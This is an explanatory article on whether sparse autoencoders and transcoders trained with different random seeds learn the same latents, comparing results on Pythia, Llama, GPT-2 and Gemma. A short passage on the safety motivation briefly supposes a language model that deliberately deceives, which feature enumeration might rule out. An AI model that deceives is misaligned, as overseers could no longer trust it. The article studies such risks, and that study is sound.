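# Why sparse autoencoders and transcoders do not recover a canonical set of concepts

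## What are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and what would make their concepts canonical?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. This activity consists of long vectors of numbers, and the sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a short list of active units. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a legal citation. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to imitate the computation of one layer of the larger network, again with only a few units active at a time. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts people can understand.

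It is unclear how much the units reflect the larger network and how much they reflect the training run that produced them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity inside Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the units had a counterpart in the other run. How much that matters depends on what people wanted from these tools.

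### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it has a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Most current models are transformers, in which the layers read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. In its simplest form, the MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are its neurons.

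One way to interpret a neural network is to work out what each neuron responds to. This sometimes works, but more often a neuron responds to several things with no visible connection. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, regard them as the reason concise explanations of a network's internals are hard to get.

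The usual explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles.

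They demonstrated the effect in tiny networks. One of them had to squeeze five artificial concepts into two numbers and then recover all five. Each concept was absent with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network computed

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. When the concepts were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare, it stored extra ones at overlapping angles. Overlap has a price, because the presence of one concept then looks like the faint presence of its neighbours. But rare concepts seldom occur together, so the price falls due seldom, and a negative bias *b* followed by the ReLU filters out much of the faint signal. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far this carries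 over, and called it very unclear what to generalise from such toys to real networks.

Superposition probably doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common concepts that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first concept, the network predicts that concept's token perfectly but otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the concepts, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss even though nothing is in superposition. This calculation and their experiments persuaded them to stop trying to build language models with monosemantic neurons and instead look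 for directions in the unmodified model after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, then a large sample of vectors might be enough to recover the list. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder is a cheap way to attack it. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder turns the activation vector **x**, with *n* entries, into a vector **f** with *m* entries, and a decoder turns **f** back into an approximation of **x**:

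$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}.$$

Usually *m* is much larger than *n*. The function σ keeps the entries of **f** nonnegative and sets most of them to zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, a learned unit that consists of a row of encoder weights and a column of the decoder matrix. The column is the latent's decoder direction. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and **f**(**x**) is the sparse code of the input. Papers often use "feature" for both a latent and the property of the text it responds to. Here, "concept" means the property, because much of the dispute is about whether latents correspond to such properties.

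Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two main parts:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda \cdot S(\mathbf{f}).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with too much activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Some architectures add a third term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

This loss doesn't measure how the language model later uses its activations, or whether a person can make sense of a latent. To interpret a latent after training, a researcher (or another language model) reads the passages that activate it most strongly and tries to describe what they share. A latent that responds to one coherent concept is called monosemantic.

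Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on an MLP layer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. They chose a simple encoder partly because it scales and partly because they distrusted stronger algorithms. Finding the sparsest code exactly is too computationally hard for the language model to be doing it, so a more powerful method might extract directions that the model cannot access.

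Ideally, training would penalise the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the main architectures handle this problem differently. The original method uses a ReLU for σ and penalises the sum of the activations, their L1 norm. This penalty also reduces activations that should be large, a side effect known as shrinkage, and it requires decoder directions of fixed length so that training cannot lower the penalty by rescaling. TopK uses no penalty. It keeps the *k* largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest, so a simple input gets as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, *k* per input on average, and after training selects activations with a fixed threshold instead. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan,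 Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, below which its activation is set to zero and above which it is unchanged. Training then penalises the number of active latents directly, using an approximate gradient.

### How a transcoder differs

A sparse autoencoder has the same vector as its input and its target. A transcoder has two different ones. It reads the vector **h** that enters an MLP and predicts the vector **h′** that comes out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, applied the idea to language models, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

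$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},$$

with *f* an activation function such as TopK. Apart from the target, the equations are those of the autoencoder. The meaning of a latent changes, though. A transcoder latent amounts to a small rule: when the input contains this pattern, add that direction to the output. Researchers can therefore put transcoders in place of the MLPs and trace how one latent's activity feeds another's, which is their main use.

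*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph (2025)* trained one TopK transcoder for every MLP it studied in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder took 4,096 numbers as input and had 131,072 latents, of which 128 could be active at a time.

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders have similar equations, and both learn a sparse code and a dictionary together. This is a reason to expect transcoders to share whatever ambiguity sparse autoencoders have. However, the argument rests on the form of the equations, and most direct measurements of disagreement are of sparse autoencoders.

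### Three numbers: L0, explained variance and cosine similarity

Researchers judge a trained dictionary first by how sparse its codes are and how well it reconstructs. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2},$$

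where **x̄** is the mean activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this number. To compare two latents, researchers usually take the cosine similarity of their decoder directions,

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|},$$

which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.

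Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the data consist of two inputs, (3, 4) and (1, 8). Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). It reconstructs (3, 4) exactly, with activations 3 and 4, and reconstructs (1, 8) as (0, 8), with only its second latent active. L0, the average number of active latents per input, is therefore 1.5. The squared errors add up to 1. The mean of the data is (2, 6), and each input lies at a squared distance of 5 from it, so the explained variance is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

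Dictionary B keeps (0, 1) but replaces (1, 0) with (0.6, 0.8). It reconstructs (3, 4) exactly, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), and still reconstructs (1, 8) as (0, 8). The explained variance is again 0.9, and L0 drops to 1. But (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose require to call two latents counterparts. This cut-off is a convention and varies. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for dictionaries trained on GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, and 0.4 for dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2.

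In practice, L0 is much smaller than the number of latents. The eight GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied have between 768 and 98,304 latents, but each has an L0 between 35 and 44.

### The hope for a complete list

Researchers wanted a single correct dictionary for safety reasons as much as out of curiosity. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and thought the most promising route was to "identify and enumerate over all features". With a full list, one could claim that no concept in the model does a particular thing, including dangerous things that nobody had thought to look for. They recognized that a model that represents the world well will have a concept of deception, because deception exists, so the useful claim would be that this concept takes no part in certain of the model's computations.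 Both kinds of claim require the whole list, because a missing concept could be the dangerous one.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that such a list exists. They had noticed that one latent in a small dictionary tends to correspond to several more specific latents in a larger one. They suggested that dictionary learning with unlimited size would return an idealised set, the "true features", and that smaller dictionaries cover the same features more coarsely. If so, dictionary size would not matter very much, because a small dictionary would summarise the full set. They called themselves agnostic about whether models really consist of such units or the units are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought some evidence leaned towards the units being real.

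Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is only one such set, complete means that it includes everything the network represents, and atomic means that no unit breaks up into smaller ones. They argue that sparse autoencoders fall short of this ideal. One of their examples is a latent for Albert Einstein that decomposes into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

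Dictionary B above has the same defect on a small scale. Its direction (0.6, 0.8) is a combination of dictionary A's directions, 0.6 of (1, 0) plus 0.8 of (0, 1). Building (1, 0) from B's directions would require a negative amount of (0, 1), which is impossible because activations cannot be negative. B is still the sparser of the two, so a training objective that rewards sparsity will select it.

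A mathematical argument suggests that the idea of a canonical set of concepts is at least coherent. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model's representation of every input is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed dictionary of *M*, and that the directions are spread out well enough for the sum to determine its components. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough to cover every combination of *K* directions, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes the representations exactly, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many directions on some inputs. They note that this does not establish that such directions exist, and one could also see the strength of the conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption. The theorem also concerns exact description, whereas a trained autoencoder always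 leaves some error, though they also prove a related result for approximate dictionaries.

### Interpretable, reproducible, and used by the model

People who say a sparse autoencoder has "found the model's concepts" tend to conflate three claims: that the latents are interpretable to humans, that independent training runs learn the same latents, and that the latents match what the model uses in its computations. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another.

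Interpretability is the easiest requirement to meet, because a direction can track a recognisable property of text whether or not the model uses that property. Bricken and colleagues worried that because their autoencoder was trained only on activations, its latents could in theory reflect structure in the training data that is irrelevant to the network's function. To address this, they removed an Arabic-script latent's contribution to the activations on one passage of Arabic script, and the model's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse. This is good evidence that the direction is involved in how the model handles Arabic, but weaker evidence that the latent is one of the model's own units, because removing a blend of two units that the model uses would also make its predictions worse.

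Agreement between runs is harder to get, and interpretable latents do not guarantee it. Paulo and Belrose found latents with clear, accurate descriptions in one run that had no counterpart in another. Even perfect agreement would not show what the model uses, since two runs of one algorithm on the same data may share the same mistakes. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two transformers trained from different random seeds. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other dictionary, against 0.46 for the typical neuron. They took this as a sign that the latents are not artefacts of dictionary learning, but allowed that they might be artefacts that appear consistently. Agreement and use do seem to be somewhat connected. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latents that recur across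 runs carry most of the signal that matters for the model's predictions.

Whether latents match what the model uses is the hardest of the three to test, because it requires knowing independently what the model uses. One solution is to build a network where the answer is known. *Sparse Transformer (2026)* uses a transformer whose MLP output is by construction a sum of a few identifiable vectors. It trains a sparse autoencoder on that output and a transcoder on the whole input-output map, then compares the learned directions with the true ones. On average, the true vectors' cosine similarity to the closest transcoder latent was 52.6% higher than to the closest autoencoder latent. This is evidence that transcoders get closer to the true vectors in that setting, but weaker evidence about ordinary language models, where the true vectors are unknown.

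*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) judges transcoder latents by another standard, the neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. It looks for latents whose encoder and decoder weights both closely align with a single neuron. In the later layers of the models examined, these latents account for roughly half or more of all latent activity. Many of the remaining latents are interpretable, but they show no comparable match to the MLP's own computation. How much this counts against them depends on whether neurons are the right standard, and researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they believed neurons were not.

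### Why a different order is not a disagreement

Before anyone can measure agreement between runs, one trivial difference has to go. The latents of a dictionary have no natural order. A reconstruction is a sum,

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i,$$

where **d***ᵢ* is the decoder direction of latent *i*, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Paulo and Belrose put it in terms of the weights: shuffle the rows of the encoder matrix (and its biases), rearrange the columns of the decoder matrix to match, and the result computes exactly the same function with exactly the same latents, though the two weight matrices may look entirely unlike. Latent 17 in one run may be latent 90,412 in another. For this reason Peng and colleagues, too, prove their dictionary unique only "up to a permutation".

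With ReLU units, a latent can also be rescaled, which is a second harmless change. Doubling its activation and halving the length of its decoder direction does not change the reconstruction. The standard practice of fixing every decoder direction at length 1 rules out this rescaling.

Paulo and Belrose pair the latents from two runs before comparing them, so that their order doesn't matter. They use the Hungarian algorithm to give each latent in one run its own partner in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity across all pairs. Two dictionaries that differ only in order then match exactly, with every pair at a similarity of 1. A latent whose partner points in a substantially different direction is a real difference between the runs.

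## How different are two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed?

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate the initial weights of a training run. It carries no information about the language model or the text, so any effect it has on the finished dictionary comes from the training procedure.

Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between dictionaries trained with different seeds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.8 between runs and argues that high consistency is attainable. Both results can be true, because the two teams measured different things on different dictionaries. All the measurements in this section are of sparse autoencoders, not transcoders.

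### Matching, with three latents

Suppose runs A and B have three latents each. The first step is to compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in A and every decoder direction in B. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **a₂** | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| **a₃** | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The simplest way to match latents is to take the largest number in each row, which gives each of A's latents its nearest neighbour in B. Here a₁ pairs with b₁ at 0.95, a₂ also pairs with b₁ at 0.80, and a₃ pairs with b₂ at 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.7, two of A's three latents have a counterpart. If we instead take the largest number in each column, b₁ pairs with a₁ at 0.95, b₂ with a₃ at 0.60 and b₃ with a₂ at 0.30, so only one of B's three latents has a counterpart.

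A one-to-one assignment doesn't allow a₁ and a₂ to share b₁. There are six ways to pair three latents with three others, and their total similarities are 1.85, 1.65, 1.50, 1.20, 0.70 and 0.60. The best one pairs a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₃, and a₃ with b₂. Latent a₂ gets b₃ even though b₂ is closer to it, because pairing b₂ with a₃ adds more to the total. Only one of the three pairs now has a similarity above 0.7. Dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents have too many possible pairings to list, but the Hungarian algorithm can find the best one in time that grows with the cube of the number of latents.

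So from A's side, the same table of similarities gives a shared fraction of one third and an average similarity of 0.62 under one-to-one matching, but two thirds and 0.78 under nearest-neighbour matching.

Nearest-neighbour matching is better for checking whether run B has anything like a₂, but checking whether the two lists coincide requires one-to-one assignment, because otherwise a single latent in B could match a whole cluster in A.

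On real dictionaries, the choice matters much less than in this example. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm matches most latents to their nearest neighbour anyway, and that the fraction of shared latents is essentially the same under both rules. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried both rules, and 97.8% of the latents matched under at least one rule were matched under both.

### Two runs, then nine

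Paulo and Belrose did most of their experiments on Pythia 160M, a small open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the model's sixth MLP, using the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. Every run used the same tokens in the same order.

Paulo and Belrose's test for a shared latent is stricter than the one in the example because it compares encoder weights as well as decoder directions, which start out identical in these autoencoders but can diverge during training. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on each and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this test, the two Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their latents.

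The similarities of the matched pairs fall into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated directions. This makes the result more convincing, because a threshold between two clusters is less arbitrary than one through the middle of a single cluster, though it is still somewhat arbitrary. Where the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner, the average similarity was 0.72, barely above the threshold, so a fair number of those pairs probably fell below it. Where they gave different partners, the average was 0.33.

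The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. Both the model and the dictionary are larger than in the Pythia experiment, so either or both could explain the drop from 42% to 30%.

Many latents missing from a second run are also missing from further runs. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, for nine in total, and matched all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

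That is far more than the roughly 1% we would expect if every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in each of the other eight runs (0.58 to the eighth power is 0.013). So latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are, with some appearing in almost every run and others in almost none. The fraction found in only one run shrank slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. Taken literally, this means that some latents would never have a counterpart in another run, however many were trained, though nine runs are limited evidence for such an extrapolation.

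They also varied the training settings. Agreement decreased with dictionary size and with *k*, and increased with longer training. It was similar across the middle layers of the model but lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, agreement was higher for dictionaries trained on MLP outputs than for those trained on the residual stream, but this did not hold for Pythia.

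### Readable latents that only one run finds

The disagreement between runs would matter less if the latents without counterparts, which Paulo and Belrose called "orphans" in their preprint, were all uninterpretable. To check this, they had a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, write a short description of each latent from 40 examples of text. The same model then judged, from the description alone, which of 200 passages activated the latent. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, since half of the passages activated the latent.

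Latents that appeared in more runs had better scores on average, and most of the orphans scored low or middling. But a significant fraction of latents found in only one run had high scores. The following pairs come from Paulo and Belrose, with the descriptions shortened and the scores in brackets:

| Cosine similarity | Latent in run 1 | Its partner in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | One or a few characters inside a longer word, often not in English (0.56) |
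| 0.27 | Definite articles and other words common in formal and legal text (0.91) | Punctuation or short words that join or separate clauses (0.46) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.99) |

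In the first three rows, the matching algorithm paired each run 1 latent with a leftover latent from run 2, not a variant of it. Someone studying how Pythia handles legal citations would find a dedicated latent for country abbreviations in run 1 but no close counterpart in run 2. Run 2's dictionary may still represent that information across several latents, which one-to-one matching cannot detect.

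These rows show that clear orphans exist, but not how common they are, because Paulo and Belrose chose the low-similarity pairs for having a high score in run 1 and a low score in run 2. All three low-similarity examples concern legal text, though with so few rows this may be chance.

### Earlier reports of near-total agreement

Before these results, researchers generally thought that seeds didn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose cite two earlier papers as finding that over 90% of latents agree between GPT-2 runs. They point out that these papers used smaller dictionaries than theirs, and ReLU encoders with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

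Architecture seems to matter more than size. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK dictionaries, even after controlling for sparsity. Size is a weaker explanation for at least one of the earlier papers. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 that started with 46,080 latents. About 26,000 latents still fired after training in the dictionary they examined most closely. That isn't much smaller than the Pythia dictionaries with 42% agreement, yet they found that runs with different seeds learned similar latents.

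In the same experiment, Braun and colleagues also trained autoencoders "end to end". They dropped the reconstruction error from the loss, inserted the autoencoder's output into GPT-2 and penalised any change in the model's predictions. Two such runs with different seeds learned quite different latents. When they added a penalty for changing the activations in later layers, the runs agreed again. They concluded that many different sets of latents can produce the same predictions by different paths through the network. The runs trained purely on the model's predictions were the least reproducible, which is evidence against the hope that focusing on what affects those predictions will single out one dictionary.

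In 2024 Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 and reported success. Their dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. But Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope autoencoder had started from the same random seed. Latent 500 in one layer's dictionary may therefore have begun as the same random direction as latent 500 in the next layer's. If training preserves some of that initial direction, the two will look alike for reasons unrelated to Gemma. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed. The same caveat applies to any study that takes similarity between Gemma Scope dictionaries as evidence that independent runs converge.

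### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With only two runs, a latent either has a counterpart or doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough runs to estimate how often each latent comes back. In their main experiment they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. Each saw the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. They then took one run as the anchor and computed a reappearance rate for each of its latents:

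$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}.$$

Here **d***ᵢ*⁽⁰⁾ is the decoder direction of latent *i* in the anchor run, and **d***ⱼ*⁽ᵏ⁾ is that of latent *j* in run *k*. The bracketed term is 1 if run *k* contains at least one latent close enough to latent *i*, and 0 otherwise. A latent with a close match in 57 of the other 95 runs has a rate of 0.6.

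The average rate was about 0.75. This is directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the average over latents is also the fraction of latents we would expect to find again in a single new run.

The rates cluster near 0 and 1, as expected from the nine Pythia runs. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In this setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% is a substantial group, although Gerasimov and colleagues describe the middle as thinly populated. Since the overall average is 0.75, latents in this group must reappear roughly 60% of the time on average.

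The comparison of architectures, all on the same GPT-2 layer with 16,384 latents, is probably the most useful part of the study. These are most of its rows:

| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
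| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity at once.

Almost no latent is unstable in the ReLU rows, which supports the earlier reports of high agreement. However, these dictionaries reconstruct worse. At an L0 of about 60, ReLU explains 83% of the variance and TopK explains 89%. Poor reconstruction can't fully explain the extra stability, because ReLU at an L0 of 91 is still more stable than TopK at an L0 of 32, even though they explain about the same share of the variance (85.6% and 86.2%). ReLU needs almost three times as many active latents to reach that level. JumpReLU has a better tradeoff between stability and reconstruction.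 At an L0 of 93, it explains as much variance as TopK at an L0 of 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

With TopK, a larger *k* improves reconstruction but reduces stability, as Paulo and Belrose also found on Pythia. A researcher who chose *k* by reconstruction alone would therefore tend to end up with less reproducible dictionaries.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens in the TopK setting. The unstable fraction fell early, then flattened out, and was still around 8% at 10 billion tokens. The stable fraction kept growing, but more and more slowly. Short training therefore explains some of the disagreement between runs, but some seems to remain however long one trains.

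Dictionary size has a less consistent effect than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the stable fraction fell in seven of the nine layers (only marginally in one) and rose in two. The unstable fraction fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia. So larger dictionaries tend to be less reproducible, but the layer can matter more than the size.

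Differences of a few percentage points in these results are weak evidence, because the figures vary between experiments even for the same layer and dictionary size. For GPT-2's layer 7 and 16,384 latents, this second set of experiments gives 8.0% of latents as unstable and 44.7% as stable, while the comparison of architectures gives 9.8% and 52.2%.

### An average similarity of 0.8

Song and colleagues think the field has been too quick to accept disagreement as a fact of life. They want researchers to report run-to-run consistency as routinely as sparsity and reconstruction, and they propose a measure for it, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of *m* latents each,

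$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\right) \right|,$$

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one. For the three-latent example above, it is 0.62. The measure has no threshold, so a pair at 0.69 counts for almost as much as a pair at 0.71. It also ignores the encoder weights. With several runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs of runs, and they say that two or three runs are enough for a steady estimate.

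Song and colleagues base part of their case on a uniqueness theorem from sparse coding. They argue that two TopK autoencoders must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly, the encoder recovers every sparse code exactly, and the data are varied enough. Real autoencoders meet these conditions only approximately at best, and nobody can check the last one on a language model, so Song and colleagues treat high scores on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, without any guarantee.

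They also tested PW-MCC on artificial data, where they could compare the learned dictionary with the true one. They drew 16 random directions in an 8-dimensional space and built each of 50,000 data points from three of them. A TopK autoencoder with 16 latents and *k* = 3 reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, while a ReLU autoencoder reached 0.63. In both cases, agreement between runs tracked agreement with the true directions during training and ended at a similar level, so PW-MCC is a good stand-in for ground-truth recovery under these conditions.

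Recovery and agreement between runs match less closely when the dictionary has the wrong size, as it presumably does on a language model. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute this gap to surplus latents, because several can fit the same true direction about equally well and different runs end up with different ones. The scoring also contributes, because the recovery score covers only the 80 latents paired with true directions, while the agreement score, PW-MCC, averages over all 160. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, recovery was 0.75 and agreement 0.60. At least in these experiments, disagreement between runs overstated how badly each run had missed the true directions.

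For language models, they trained seven architectures on the residual stream of Pythia 160M (16,384 latents, three seeds) and Gemma 2 2B (65,536 latents, two seeds). Their scores for four of these were:

| Architecture | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK scores highest and ReLU lowest, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. The likely cause is dead latents, which never or almost never fire. They get little or no training signal, so training does not push them toward the same place in two runs, and a plain average counts each of them as much as a latent that fires often. Song and colleagues found many dead latents in their ReLU dictionaries and attribute the low score to them. Gerasimov and colleagues added a term to the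 training loss that gives dead latents a training signal, which may be why their ReLU dictionaries did so well. If this is right, the two teams disagree less about ReLU itself than about ReLU dictionaries with many dead latents. JumpReLU's score also rises from 0.49 on one model to 0.74 on the other, which is another reason not to rank architectures from a single experiment.

Consistency also depended on how often a latent fired. In the Pythia TopK dictionaries, average similarity was 0.51 for matched pairs that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than about 26,700 times per million. Paulo and Belrose saw the same tendency at the extremes, but in their data many latents without counterparts fired more often than those found in every run, so frequency only imperfectly predicts whether a latent will recur across seeds.

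Song and colleagues tested whether latents with similar directions also have similar descriptions. They had GPT-4.1 describe both latents in a matched pair and rate how similar the descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. This is some evidence that cosine similarity tracks the similarity in meaning that people care about, although each group had only 20 pairs.

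### Why the headline figures differ

| Source | Dictionary (all TopK) | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output, 32,768 latents | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both at 0.7 or above | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output, 131,000 latents | The same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, 16,384 latents | Any latent with decoder similarity of 0.7 or above | 75% |
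| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream, 16,384 latents | Average decoder similarity of matched pairs | 0.82 |

A pair of nearly unrelated latents with a similarity of 0.3 still adds 0.3 to the sum, so an average similarity of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of latents have a counterpart. The average can be high even when a sizeable minority of latents has no real match. In one pair of Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Some of those pairs fall between 0.58 and the usual threshold of 0.7, so the fraction above 0.7 must be lower. About 8% of the pairs were below 0.34, which is close to the unstable fraction that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2.

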